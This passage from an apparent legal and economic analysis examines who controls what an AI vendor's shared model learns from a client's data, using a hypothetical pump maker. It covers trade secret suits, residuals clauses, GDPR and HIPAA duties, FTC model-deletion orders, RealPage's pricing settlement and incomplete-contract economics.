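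If the contract allowed the vendor to train the shared model on the pump maker's data during the three-year term, the vendor might argue after the contract ends that it built the model with permission and is now only selling the model's output. To win, the pump maker would have to show that the permission also limited what the vendor could do with the finished model. A court would therefore still have to interpret the contract, but trade secret law adds stronger remedies once the pump maker has shown that the vendor went beyond its permission.

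### Suits over training data

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to trade secret suits against competitors and former employees. Some suits allege that people took files when they left. In April 2026, for example, a biopharmaceutical consulting firm accused a former contractor of using thousands of its files to start an AI-powered rival (Payne, 2026, *Biopharma Co. Says Ex-Worker Used Files To Build AI Rival*).

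*Fastcase v. Alexi* is much closer to the pump maker's situation, because Alexi got the data under a contract. In December 2021, Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its collection of American case law to Alexi, a Toronto company that at the time sold research memos prepared by AI and checked by lawyers. The licence allowed use only for "internal research purposes" and barred commercial or competing uses. Fastcase's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Alexi trained its models on the collection and became a rival research service. Court decisions are public, so the trade secret Fastcase claims is the way it structured, tagged and organised them.

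Alexi has not denied training on Fastcase's data. Before the suit, its lawyers wrote that Alexi had been paying Fastcase nearly $250,000 a year precisely so that it could use the data for its generative AI. When it sought an emergency court order, Alexi argued in its *Memo in Support of TRO* (2025) that all the claims, including the trade secret claim, fail if the licence allowed what it did. The judge refused to order Fastcase to restore Alexi's access to the data, according to LawNext's *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025).

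LawNext's *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026) describes what the two sides planned to argue at a hearing in July. Alexi says its research is still internal because only its own software, on its own systems, searches the database. Fastcase replies that Alexi's customers now direct the research themselves through a chat window, and that automating a service for customers doesn't make it internal. Alexi adds that "commercial purposes" can't include every paid product, since Fastcase knew from the start that Alexi sold memos for profit. Robert Ambrogi expects that if Alexi wins, data owners will see that they need to explicitly ban any AI uses they want to prevent. The pump maker could face the same dispute over a clause that lets the vendor use its records "to provide the services".

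Another suit involves zvelo, which licenses out a database of tens of millions of web addresses sorted by category. Netskope, a security company, took out a licence in 2016. According to JD Supra, zvelo alleges that Netskope trained its own AI classifier on the database and kept using zvelo's technology after choosing not to renew. zvelo also says that this exposed its data publicly, but it can bring a trade secret claim without proving any exposure if the licence limited how Netskope could use the database.

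Not every suit over training includes a trade secret claim. In September 2026 the Association of Corporate Counsel, a professional body for companies' in-house lawyers, sued The L Suite over its AI tool, Lloyd. The association alleges that The L Suite trained Lloyd on the association's proprietary materials, according to Law360's *In-House Atty Org. Says Rival Ripped Off Data For AI Tool*. *L'ACC poursuit une legaltech pour son IA* (Vernier, 2026) lists the claims as trademark infringement, unfair competition and copyright infringement. A trade secret claim would probably have been difficult because an association that circulates its research to members has trouble showing that the research is secret.

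### Infringing goods

The Trade Secrets Directive also covers "infringing goods", which it defines as goods whose "design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing" significantly benefits from a secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. Making, selling, importing or storing such goods is itself unlawful if a company knew or should have known about the misuse. This could help the pump maker if the vendor trained the shared model outside the EU and then sold it in the EU, or if another company bought the model.

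It is unclear whether a model counts as "goods". The word usually refers to physical things, but in *The Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021), a case about sales agents, the EU's Court of Justice held that it can include downloaded software with a permanent licence. On that reasoning, a vendor that sells copies of the shared model may be selling goods. A vendor that keeps the model on its own servers and charges for forecasts looks more like it is selling a service.

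The model must also benefit "significantly". Suppose the shared model predicts 80 out of every 100 failures, and would predict 79 without the pump maker's records. Few judges would call that difference significant. But if only the pump maker had records of an unusual seal, the model might predict 70 out of 100 failures of that seal with those records and 20 without them. The pump maker could argue that this is enough, since the definition refers to a product's characteristics and functioning and doesn't require the whole product to be better.

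| Product | Is it "goods"? | Does it significantly benefit from the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter sold to a rival | Possibly | Yes |
| Copies of the shared model | Possibly | Only if the log added something that other clients' records did not |
| Forecasts sold online | Probably a service | As for the shared model |
| A rival's pump, redesigned after the forecasts | Yes | Perhaps, if the forecasts led to the new design |

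The last row shows how far the rule might extend. If a rival studied the forecasts, worked out why its seals failed and redesigned them, the new pumps could be infringing goods. The rival would probably not be liable until it had reason to know about the misuse, for instance from a letter sent by the pump maker.

### The skill a worker takes away

The vendor's best reply comes from employment law. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a company sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. Its sales manager, Fowler, left and started a competing business in the same area with several former colleagues. The company sued over their use of what they knew about its customers, routes, delivery times and prices. The English Court of Appeal rejected the claim. It held that former employees must keep trade secrets and equally sensitive information confidential, but may use other information that has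 become part of their own skill and knowledge.

American courts have a similar rule. Companies may share secrets with their staff without losing protection, but they lose it if the information becomes part of an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. Camilla Hrdy argues in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (2019) that this can happen even if no competitor knows the information. The EU directive also protects employees' freedom to use experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their work.

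A vendor could argue that its model is like an experienced consulting engineer. An engineer who has worked for 40 pump makers gives the next one better advice, and nobody expects the engineer to forget what the first 40 taught. Morris and colleagues observed models shifting from storing details to learning general patterns, which is at least a little like gaining experience. The Faccenda judges also asked whether the disputed information could easily be separated from what the worker was free to use, and nobody can separate the pump maker's contribution from the rest of a shared model. A strict rule might also hurt the manufacturers, because each gets better forecasts from what the model learned from the others.

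The pump maker could answer that the courts created the rule to let people earn a living. Workers can't leave their knowledge behind when they change jobs, but the vendor could have trained an adapter and kept the pump maker's records out of the shared model. If the records' contribution can't be separated now, that is because the vendor mixed it in. A vendor can also copy its weights exactly, run them for thousands of users at once and keep them indefinitely, whereas an engineer helps one new employer at a time, misremembers things and eventually retires.

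Timing also weakens the comparison with Fowler. An employee owes a stricter duty of loyalty during employment than after it, and a vendor that trains a shared model during the contract is serving the pump maker's rivals while the pump maker is still paying it. This is like a sales manager working for two competing firms at once. In Faccenda, the court also noted that an employee breaches the duty of loyalty by copying a customer list, or deliberately memorising one, for use after leaving. A vendor that trains on a client's records is also deliberately retaining their contents.

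On balance, the pump maker has the better argument. Information that engineers across the industry already know isn't secret, so the vendor needs no exception to use it. An exception for models would matter only for information that is still secret, such as how the unusual seal behaves, which the pump maker has the strongest reason to protect. Refusing the exception would mainly burden vendors that want to learn from several clients at once, and they can ask those clients for permission.

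### Residuals clauses

Some companies write a version of the workers' rule into their contracts as a residuals clause, which typically lets a company that receives confidential information use whatever its staff retain in their "unaided memory". Large technology firms often ask for one because their engineers talk to many partners and can't always tell where an idea came from. The clause usually excludes anything staff memorised on purpose, and it often gives no licence under the other side's patents or copyrights.

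This wording fits people better than software. A model has no unaided memory in the ordinary sense, since the computer reads the weights from storage each time it loads the model. Even if the weights were memory, the vendor trained them on purpose. An ordinary residuals clause therefore probably doesn't let the vendor keep what the shared model learned. But a vendor could offer a clause about information that its "personnel or systems" retain. The pump maker should refuse it, because it could cover everything in the weights.

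Even the ordinary residuals clause leaves a gap. Suppose one of the vendor's engineers works on the pump maker's adapter and notices that the overnight change in bearing temperature is the best early sign of failure. After the contract ends, the engineer could remember this and add the overnight change as an input to the shared model, which the vendor would then retrain on the other 39 clients' records. The pump maker's rivals would benefit from the insight even though its records played no part in the training. To prevent this, the pump maker could delete the clause or have it exclude trade secrets. At a minimum, the clause should state that training a model on the pump maker's information, or asking a trained model about it, doesn't count as unaided memory.

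### Proving that the vendor used the secret

The pump maker must first say exactly what its secret is. An article from the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY) describes a recent case in which the AI company xAI sought an injunction, claiming that its training datasets were trade secrets. The court accepted that training datasets could qualify but refused the injunction because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and hadn't shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. A claim to "our maintenance know-how" would probably fail for the same reason. A description such as "the log of failures from 2006 to 2026, with the readings from the four weeks before each one" would do better.

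Courts disagree about how early a plaintiff has to be this specific, which matters because the vendor has most of the evidence. The article reports that federal courts in New York and elsewhere now expect more detail in the complaint. California makes plaintiffs who sue under state law identify their secrets before they can demand the other side's documents. But in *Quintara v. Ruifeng* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the federal statute contains no such requirement.

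Next, the pump maker must show that the vendor used the secret. If it has neither the vendor's training logs nor an admission like Alexi's, American courts often let a jury infer use if the defendant had access to the secret and then made something similar. Some courts then expect the defendant to produce evidence that it developed its product independently.

Similarity is weak evidence when the model learned from 40 clients, so the unusual seal is a better test. If no other client had records of that seal, and the shared model forecasts the seal's failures well when a rival starts using it, the vendor would struggle to explain the model's accuracy unless it had learned from the log.

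The most important choice here is whether the pump maker claims the log or the pattern as its trade secret. If it claims the pattern, the vendor can answer that the model would have learned the same pattern from the other 39 clients' records, and that the pattern was probably never secret. If it claims the log, training on it without permission is a use of the secret, whatever the other records contain. The vendor can still argue that the log made little difference, but that mainly affects the remedy. Under the federal statute, the pump maker has three years to sue after it discovers the misuse or should have discovered it. That may not help a client that never learns that its data improved its rivals' forecasts.

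### Injunctions, profits and royalties

An injunction usually lasts about as long as the head start the misuse gave the defendant. In *Winston Research v. 3M* (1965), former 3M employees had used the company's secrets to build a competing tape recorder. A federal appeals court approved a two-year ban, roughly the time a legitimate competitor would have needed to build such a machine once the secrets were public. Similarly, if a court limits the length of a ban under the EU directive, the ban must last long enough to remove any commercial advantage from the misuse.

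Suppose the vendor could have collected equivalent records of the unusual seal from other manufacturers in nine months. A court might then ban it from selling forecasts for that seal for only nine months, though the pump maker might want a permanent ban. If the dispute takes more than nine months to reach judgment, the pump maker may get only money.

Courts can also let the defendant keep using a secret and pay for it. American judges may do this in exceptional circumstances, and a ban that would cut off 39 innocent clients might qualify. The EU directive offers this option only to companies that didn't know at first, and had no reason to know, that someone was misusing a secret. A vendor that knowingly went beyond its contract couldn't use this option, but a company that bought the model from the vendor might be able to. EU judges must still weigh the harm to other people before they order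 a ban. They can also order a company to remove the "infringing quality" from its goods, which for a model would mean retraining it without the log.

American law has three main measures of damages: the owner's loss, any unjust gain to the defendant that the loss doesn't already include, or a reasonable royalty instead of both. If the vendor charges each of its 39 remaining clients an extra $10,000 a year for the seal forecasts, it earns $292,500 from them over the nine months, before costs. A 10 per cent royalty on that would be $29,250, less than a third of the pump maker's annual fee. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, a court can add up to twice the award.

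The pump maker would get more if it could claim what the vendor saved by not collecting its own data. Fastcase, for example, says that digitising even part of its material would cost between $5 million and $10 million. Federal appeals courts disagree about when a plaintiff can recover such savings:

- In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020), Tata's staff had downloaded confidential documents about Epic's health records software and compared it with their own company's product. The court upheld an award of $140 million for the benefit to Tata, including the research costs it avoided, although Epic had not shown that Tata copied anything into its product.
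- In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), a former subcontractor had used TriZetto's secrets to compete for its work. The court cancelled an award of $285 million in avoided development costs, because the misuse had not destroyed the value of the secrets and an injunction had stopped it.

The second decision hurts a client with a knowledge leak, because the client's rivals benefit from the log without seeing it. The log therefore stays secret and keeps much of its value.

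To set a royalty, a court would look for the price that a willing buyer and seller would have agreed on. Few public deals offer a comparison, but Brown discusses Google's reported plan to buy Spirit Airlines' business data, with identifying details removed, for $10 million. The pump maker's log would be worth far less, though perhaps more per record because it covers one narrow subject. A court would also have to decide whether the contract's liability cap covers trade secret claims.

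Fastcase also asks the court, under its contract claim, to make Alexi destroy any embeddings and model weights derived from its data. Under its trade secret claims, it asks for money and an order that stops Alexi from using or keeping the data. This may suggest that its lawyers thought the contract was the safer basis for an order against the weights.

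## Privacy, health and competition rules that override the contract

Most of the rights described so far belong to the pump maker, so it can waive them. It can't waive the privacy rights of the technicians named in its repair logs, and a hospital can't waive its patients' rights. Competition law protects buyers from sellers who coordinate their prices. Regulators can use some of these rules to make a vendor delete a model, but the rules rarely give the client control of the model.

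### Processors and controllers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. When the vendor trains an adapter that the pump maker ordered, the pump maker is the controller of the technicians' details and the vendor is a processor. Under Article 28, their contract must require the vendor to delete or return all the personal data when the service ends, as the pump maker chooses, and to delete any remaining copies unless EU or national law requires it to keep them.

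If the vendor also uses the logs to train the shared model for its own business, it becomes a controller for that use under Article 28. It must then have its own legal basis for the training, inform the technicians and answer their requests. It can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for training without a legal basis. The pump maker's permission means only that the training doesn't breach the contract. Venable warns that a client that lets its vendor become a controller may have to update its own privacy policy. Under some US state laws, the arrangement could also count as a "sale" of personal data, which people can opt out of.

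Most of the pump maker's log is about machines, but the personal data in it is easy to miss. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, is revising its advice on when data is anonymous. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat a car's service record as relating to the mechanic if someone uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. An unnamed repair entry could likewise relate to a technician if the pump maker compares repair times and has a roster of who was on shift. If a dataset mixes personal and anonymous records and nobody treats them separately, the GDPR applies to all of it. One column of names could therefore bring twenty years of vibration readings under the GDPR, so the pump maker should delete that column before it hands over the log.

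Replacing the names in the log with staff numbers may not take it outside the GDPR. The EDPB judges whether data is personal from the point of view of whoever decides how to use it. If the pump maker keeps the list that matches numbers to names, the log is still personal data for a vendor that trains the adapter on its behalf, even if the vendor never sees the list. But if the vendor trains the shared model for its own purposes and can't get the list, the log may be anonymous to it. The vendor could therefore have fewer GDPR duties when it works for itself than when it works for the client.

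That would not relieve the pump maker of its own duties. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller must tell people who will receive their data even if the recipient can't identify them. A vendor's contractual promise not to identify anyone helps only a little, because the EDPB does not accept a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one and wants technical measures as well. The EDPB's guidelines are still a draft, and the public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

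### When weights are personal data

Article 28 covers the weights only if they are personal data themselves. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, argued that some models are, at a time when most lawyers thought of models only as intellectual property. They relied on two kinds of attack:

- In model inversion, an attacker who knows some facts about a person uses the model to work out others from its training data. Researchers had done this with a model that sets doses of a blood thinner, inferring patients' genetic markers from their demographic details.
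- In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a person's records were in the training data. That can be sensitive enough if, for example, everyone in the data has dementia.

The GDPR counts pseudonymised data, in which codes replace the names and someone keeps the key separately, as personal data. Veale and colleagues compared a model vulnerable to attack to such a dataset, with the attacker's other information as the key, though they knew of no attack of this kind outside research. Since the *SRB* ruling, the comparison gives less support for treating a model as personal data, because pseudonymised data can be anonymous for a company with no realistic way to get the key, and by analogy so can a model.

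In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view, arguing that a large language model stores no personal data because its weights record only relationships between fragments of words. Under that approach, a technician could object to the model's outputs but not to the model itself.

In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract a person's data from the weights or obtain it, even by accident, by querying the model. The assessment must consider every method that the vendor or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to provide personal data, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can't count as anonymous. For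 other models, regulators decide case by case, using evidence that the vendor supplies.

The EDPB's approach fits the research on memorisation better than Hamburg's does, and it resembles the Munich court's view that a model can contain song lyrics. But it leaves many models outside the GDPR. In the model with one weight, nobody could learn anything about a technician from the number 4.9, even if both records included a name. A shared model that only forecasts how many days a pump has left is probably anonymous too. An adapter that writes repair advice is riskier if the vendor trained it on logs that include names, since it might answer a question about a seal with the name of the person who replaced it.

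If the adapter is personal data, the vendor must delete or return it when the contract ends. The pump maker could try to choose return to get a copy of the weights, which most providers refuse in their terms. This is unlikely to work, because Article 28 is meant to protect the technicians and the vendor could offer to remove their names instead.

The EDPB also says a regulator can fine a vendor that trains a model unlawfully, or make it erase the data concerned. If the vendor can't erase only that data, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, so the regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. A company that acquires the model should check where the training data came from, and it can't ignore an earlier ruling against the vendor.

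However, if the vendor can prove that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. The regulator could still punish the vendor for the training. But the GDPR may do very little about the "knowledge leak", because the pattern that predicts a failure doesn't identify anyone.

### The proposed EU reform

The reform that could change the Data Act would also amend the GDPR. White reports that member states rejected the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), they agreed instead on a new article that would confirm that a company can develop and run a model on the basis of its "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, though lawyers have disputed it. The company would still have to weigh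 its interest against those of the people the data describes, who could object.

Stricter conditions would apply to sensitive data such as health records, which would be allowed in the training data only incidentally. A company that found such records would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. An output filter might therefore satisfy the law in some cases where removing the records from the weights would be too difficult.

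Under the member states' text, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that can't identify anyone, but processors would always remain subject to the GDPR. The distinction is close to the one in the EDPB's draft guidelines.

The privacy group noyb sees "massive loopholes for AI" in the agreement (*AI*, 2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), Rudl (2026) says it protects trade secrets while weakening privacy. Germany, which voted against it, complains that the protection for trade secrets is too weak, according to Cornelißen. The European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, and everything could still change.

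Even if the new article becomes law and gives the vendor a legal basis for training on the technicians' details, doing so without the pump maker's permission could still break a confidentiality clause.

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator set out its expectations of generative AI developers on 8 October 2026. Jameson found in *Mind the gap* that these are broadly similar to the EDPB's but differ on documentation and the treatment of sensitive data.

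### Patient records in the United States

If the client is a hospital instead of a pump maker, the US health privacy law, HIPAA, requires it to sign a business associate agreement with any vendor that handles patient information for it. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy all the patient information it still holds in any form, "if feasible". If that isn't feasible, the vendor must keep protecting the information and may use it only for the purposes that make its return or destruction infeasible.

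The exception suits backups that the vendor can't edit and files it has to keep for a lawsuit. It wouldn't help much with a shared model, even if the vendor argued that removing one hospital's records would mean retraining. If the weights contain patient information, the vendor could keep the model but couldn't sell its predictions, because selling predictions isn't what makes destruction infeasible. The vendor would do better to argue that the weights contain no patient information, in which case it has nothing to return.

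Vendors can avoid the question by de-identifying the records before training. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the purpose is legal rather than technical, because privacy rules apply to data that identifies people. HIPAA offers two methods. The vendor can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and detailed addresses, as long as it doesn't know of a way to identify a patient from the rest. Or a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA no longer covers the result, so the vendor can train on it and keep it.

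The vendor needs the hospital's permission to de-identify patient records, because de-identification is itself a use of patient information. Foley & Lardner warn that the commercial contract and the business associate agreement sometimes conflict on whether the vendor may do it. If the contract allows de-identification and the business associate agreement forbids it, the latter probably prevails, because such agreements usually have a clause giving them priority.

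Under HIPAA, training a model on patient records that have not been de-identified generally requires each patient's authorisation, unless the training counts as part of the hospital's own "health care operations". A vendor could argue that it does when the result is an adapter that only the hospital uses, say to reduce readmissions. For a shared model, the vendor's best argument is a rule that lets it combine several hospitals' records to analyse their operations, if their agreements permit it. That rule would cover a comparison of infection rates, but would be harder to apply to a product that the vendor sells to a hospital that contributed no records.

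The permission to de-identify may therefore matter more to the hospital than the deletion clause. A vendor with that permission could de-identify all the data in the last week of the contract, destroy the originals and keep the de-identified copy indefinitely.

### California's definition of personal information

Since January 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. Residents, whether employees or consumers, can ask large businesses to delete their personal information. A technician in California could therefore ask the pump maker to delete their details, and the pump maker would have to pass the request to its vendor, whose adapter might contain them.

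The law doesn't explain how to delete something from a model. The vendor could argue that an output filter is enough because a system that blocks a name is no longer capable of outputting it, but the system is still capable if someone can get around the filter. The EDPB's test is stricter in one respect, since it also considers whether someone with the weights could extract the data directly.

California gives vendors more freedom than the EU does to learn from client data. Unless the contract forbids it, California's regulations let a service provider use personal information from a client to improve its own services, as long as it doesn't use the information to work for someone else. In one of the regulators' examples, a company that sends marketing emails may study how one client's customers respond and offer the improved service to everyone, but it can't use that client's address list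 for another client. A shared model that learns general patterns seems to resemble the improved service, while one that can reproduce names seems more like the address list.

### Model deletion orders

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done the most to make companies destroy models. It has used its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices when companies misled people about their data or misused it. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is a product of the data it learned from, so deleting the data alone would leave the company with the benefit. One of the earliest orders, in 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had misled Facebook users about what it collected. The firm had to destroy the data and any algorithms that originated from it, even in part.

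The 2021 order against Everalbum is an example of such an order. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used faces from its users' photos to develop face recognition software. It sold the software to businesses without giving them the photos. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the content of closed accounts indefinitely after promising to delete it. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

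The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete its face embeddings, the lists of numbers that describe each face, except those of users who had given express consent by then. Within the same 90 days it had to destroy every model developed "in whole or in part" with Ever users' biometric information, even if those users had since consented. Everalbum had to confirm each step in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and list anything it kept because of a lawsuit or another legal duty.

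If the pump maker's vendor received an order with this wording, it would lose the whole shared model, although the pump maker supplied only 2.5 per cent of the records. The vendor could not keep the model and unlearn the pump maker's part, but it could train a new model on the other 39 clients' records. An adapter would limit the loss, because the vendor had not used the pump maker's records to develop the base model.

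Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the requirement an "important course correction". According to JOLT Digest, he had in mind settlements in which Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking an earlier order, but both kept the algorithms they had built or improved with the data. The FTC has since used the remedy in several other cases.

| Case | Why the FTC acted | What the company had to destroy |
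|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Misled Facebook users about data collection | The data and algorithms that originated from it |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users about face recognition and deletion | Photos, face embeddings and models |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and models built with it |
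| Edmodo (2023) | Collected pupils' data without valid consent | The data and models built with it |
| Ring (2023) | Let staff watch customers' private videos and trained algorithms on videos without consent | Videos it had unlawfully reviewed and models derived from them |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Used face recognition in shops without reasonable safeguards | Photos and the models built with them |
| Avast (2024) | Sold browsing data after promising to protect users' privacy | The data and algorithms derived from it |

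None of these cases required proof of ownership. The FTC acted because a company had misled people, collected data unlawfully or, in Rite Aid's case, used it in a way that harmed them. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used a system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It had bought the technology from outside vendors, and the order required it to tell third parties to delete the photos and anything they had developed from them. A vendor can therefore lose a model because of what its client did, so it has good reason to make the client promise that it collected its data lawfully.

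The Edmodo case is the closest to a client-vendor relationship, because Edmodo ran an online learning platform for schools. The FTC alleged that Edmodo relied on schools to get parents' consent without giving the schools the information they needed. It also alleged that Edmodo used pupils' data for advertising, which a school can't authorise on parents' behalf. The schools' agreement didn't protect Edmodo, because the rights belonged to the children and their parents.

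Only the FTC can enforce the statute behind these orders, so a client such as the pump maker could complain but not sue. If the FTC did act, the vendor would destroy the model, and the pump maker would get neither a copy nor a share of the profits. Most of the companies agreed to their orders in settlements, and no court seems to have decided in a contested case whether the FTC can make a company destroy a model.

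In January 2024 FTC staff applied the same ideas to AI companies that sell access to their models. They warned that a company may break the law if it promises, in a contract or in marketing material, not to train on its customers' data and then does so, directly or through a workaround. Hiding an important fact could break the law just as lying could. The staff also noted that an AI provider can learn a lot about its business customers, such as how fast they are growing. They added that the FTC had already made companies delete models.

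The pump maker could use this warning if its vendor's brochure promised never to train on client data. Many contracts exclude promises made outside the signed document. Such a clause can defeat a contract claim based on the brochure, but it doesn't stop the FTC from acting. But a staff warning is not a binding rule, and every order in the table protected individuals. The FTC would have to go considerably further to protect a manufacturer whose vibration readings improved its competitors' forecasts.

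### Pricing software trained on rivals' data

Most of these laws make a vendor safer if its clients permit it to pool their data, but under competition law an agreement to pool data can itself be the offence. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that the company used this information to recommend prices to competing landlords. The landlords didn't have to see each other's records, because the software could coordinate their rents.

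RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025, subject to a court's approval, without admitting wrongdoing. It restricts the software in two places:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competitors' non-public, competitively sensitive data.
- When RealPage trains the underlying models, it may use non-public data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It may not train on active leases.

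RealPage also agreed not to use models that estimate effects on rents for any area smaller than a state, and to remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. A court-appointed monitor was to check compliance.

The limit on training matters because the Justice Department did not need to show that the models had memorised any lease. Unlike copyright and the GDPR, the settlement covers the general patterns in the weights, though its purpose is to protect tenants. A model can still learn from older data how demand changes with the seasons, but that data reveals less about what a rival is charging now.

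The failure forecasts that the pump maker's vendor sells carry little of this risk, because pooling technical records tends to improve products without affecting how anyone sets prices. The risk would grow if the vendor added a tool that recommends prices for spare parts, trained on all 40 manufacturers' sales. If RealPage's limits applied to that tool, it could not train on a sale made in March 2026 until March 2027. It also could not look up one manufacturer's private prices while advising another. Those limits bind only RealPage, but a vendor's lawyers would probably treat them as a guide to what the Justice Department will accept.

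State laws can go further. Since January 2026, California has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing a business into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. The definition covers any method that two or more businesses use and that relies on competitors' data, public or not. Collecting the prices from websites would therefore not by itself protect a vendor.

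The limits on RealPage do little for a landlord that leaves, because they depend on how old the data is, regardless of whether the landlord is still a client. If the contract allows it, RealPage can keep training its models on a former client's old leases.

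## How the allocation of rights changes what firms share and build

A clause on who controls the shared model after the contract ends also affects what the pump maker and the vendor do while it runs. A pump maker that expects to lose control of what the model learned has less reason to prepare its records carefully, and a vendor with the same expectation has less reason to build anything on them. Either company may decide not to start. Economists first studied this problem in dealings between factories and suppliers, and have more recently applied that work to data.

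### Data that many firms can use at once

Economists call a bearing a rival good because it can't be in two pumps at once. The failure log is non-rival, so the pump maker, the vendor and 39 competitors could all train on it without using any of it up.

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built a theory of economic growth on the fact that many firms can use the same data at once. In the theory's simplest form, a firm's output is its labour multiplied by D^η, where D is the data it can use and η measures how much data matters. Suppose 40 pump makers have logs of equal size and η is 0.05. If each trains only on its own log, D is 1. If they all share, D is 40 for each, and output rises by a factor of 40^0.05, or about 1.2, with no extra labour. The example omits two parts of the full formula, which gives a firm's own data a separate weight and accounts for the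 extra data that extra output generates.

Jones and Tonetti distinguish data from ideas, which they define as instructions for making something. In a self-driving car, the recordings of expert drivers are data and the trained algorithm is an idea. On that view, the pump maker's log is data and the model's weights are closer to an idea. Both are non-rival, so the vendor can return the whole log and still keep what the model learned, which would be impossible with a borrowed machine.

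Jones and Tonetti conclude that firms that own data may hoard it because a rival with better data may take their market. They also conclude that giving consumers the rights to their data can come close to the best outcome. Consumers care about privacy, but they gain by selling the same data to many firms.

In Jones and Tonetti's theory, the pump maker is the firm that hoards data, so the theory doesn't support giving it the rights. The factories that run the pumps are the consumers, and they gain when any manufacturer learns to predict failures better. The EU Data Act, which gives those factories a say over the readings from connected pumps, is closer to what Jones and Tonetti have in mind.

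Data is also hard to take back. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes it as only partly excludable, because its owner can restrict access but anyone with access can easily copy it. Once the vendor has the log, the pump maker depends on its contract and secrecy law for protection.

### Uses that no contract mentions

Suppose that two years after the contract ends, the vendor finds that the shared model is good at setting insurance premiums for industrial equipment, a use neither side foresaw when they signed. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that unforeseen uses like this make data contracts necessarily incomplete. A licence can't list every future use, or every dataset that somebody might combine with the licensed one.

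Somebody still has to decide about the insurance product. Economists use the term "residual control right" for the right to decide on uses that a contract doesn't mention. This is different from a residuals clause, which covers what a company's staff remember.

The idea comes from Grossman and Hart (1986), who asked in *The costs and benefits of ownership* when a company should buy another instead of contracting with it. They define ownership as the purchase of all the residual rights in an asset. Gaining control makes the buyer's effort more productive, but losing it makes the other side's effort less productive. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another when the gain is larger than the loss.

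The allocation of rights matters to the pump maker and its vendor because some of the work that makes the learning valuable is hard to describe in a contract. The Coase theorem implies that if they could write a complete contract and bargain at no cost, they would agree on whatever produced the largest total gain, and the initial allocation would only determine who paid whom.

### A worked example

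The figures here are invented. They are in units of $100,000 and cover the years after the contract ends.

Training the shared model on the pump maker's records earns the vendor $3 million, equivalent to about $15,400 a year from each of its 39 remaining clients for five years. It also makes rivals' pumps more reliable, which costs the pump maker $1.2 million in lost profits. The joint gain is $1.8 million.

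Each side can increase this gain during the contract:

- The pump maker can spend 6 on labelling. Its engineers go through old entries such as "replaced seal" and record whether the seal had worn out or somebody had fitted it badly. This adds 15 to what the vendor can earn.
- The vendor can spend 10 on engineering, rebuilding its forecasting system around the pump maker's sensors. This adds 18.

Both are worth doing, and together they bring the total to 18 + (15 − 6) + (18 − 10) = 35. But if the contract can't require either, because a court couldn't easily tell careful work from careless work, each side decides for itself and has already spent the money by the time the contract ends.

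If the pump maker controls the learning when the contract ends, the vendor needs its permission to keep using what the shared model learned. Suppose they bargain and split the gain from continued use equally. Labelling adds 15 and costs the pump maker 6. The pump maker expects to receive half the gain, 7.5, so it labels. Engineering adds 18 and costs the vendor 10. The vendor expects to receive only 9, so it doesn't build.

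If the vendor controls what the model learned, it keeps all 18 and builds. The pump maker gets nothing for its labels, so it doesn't make them.

| | Pump maker controls the learning | Vendor controls the learning | Both invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker labels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vendor builds | No | Yes | Yes |
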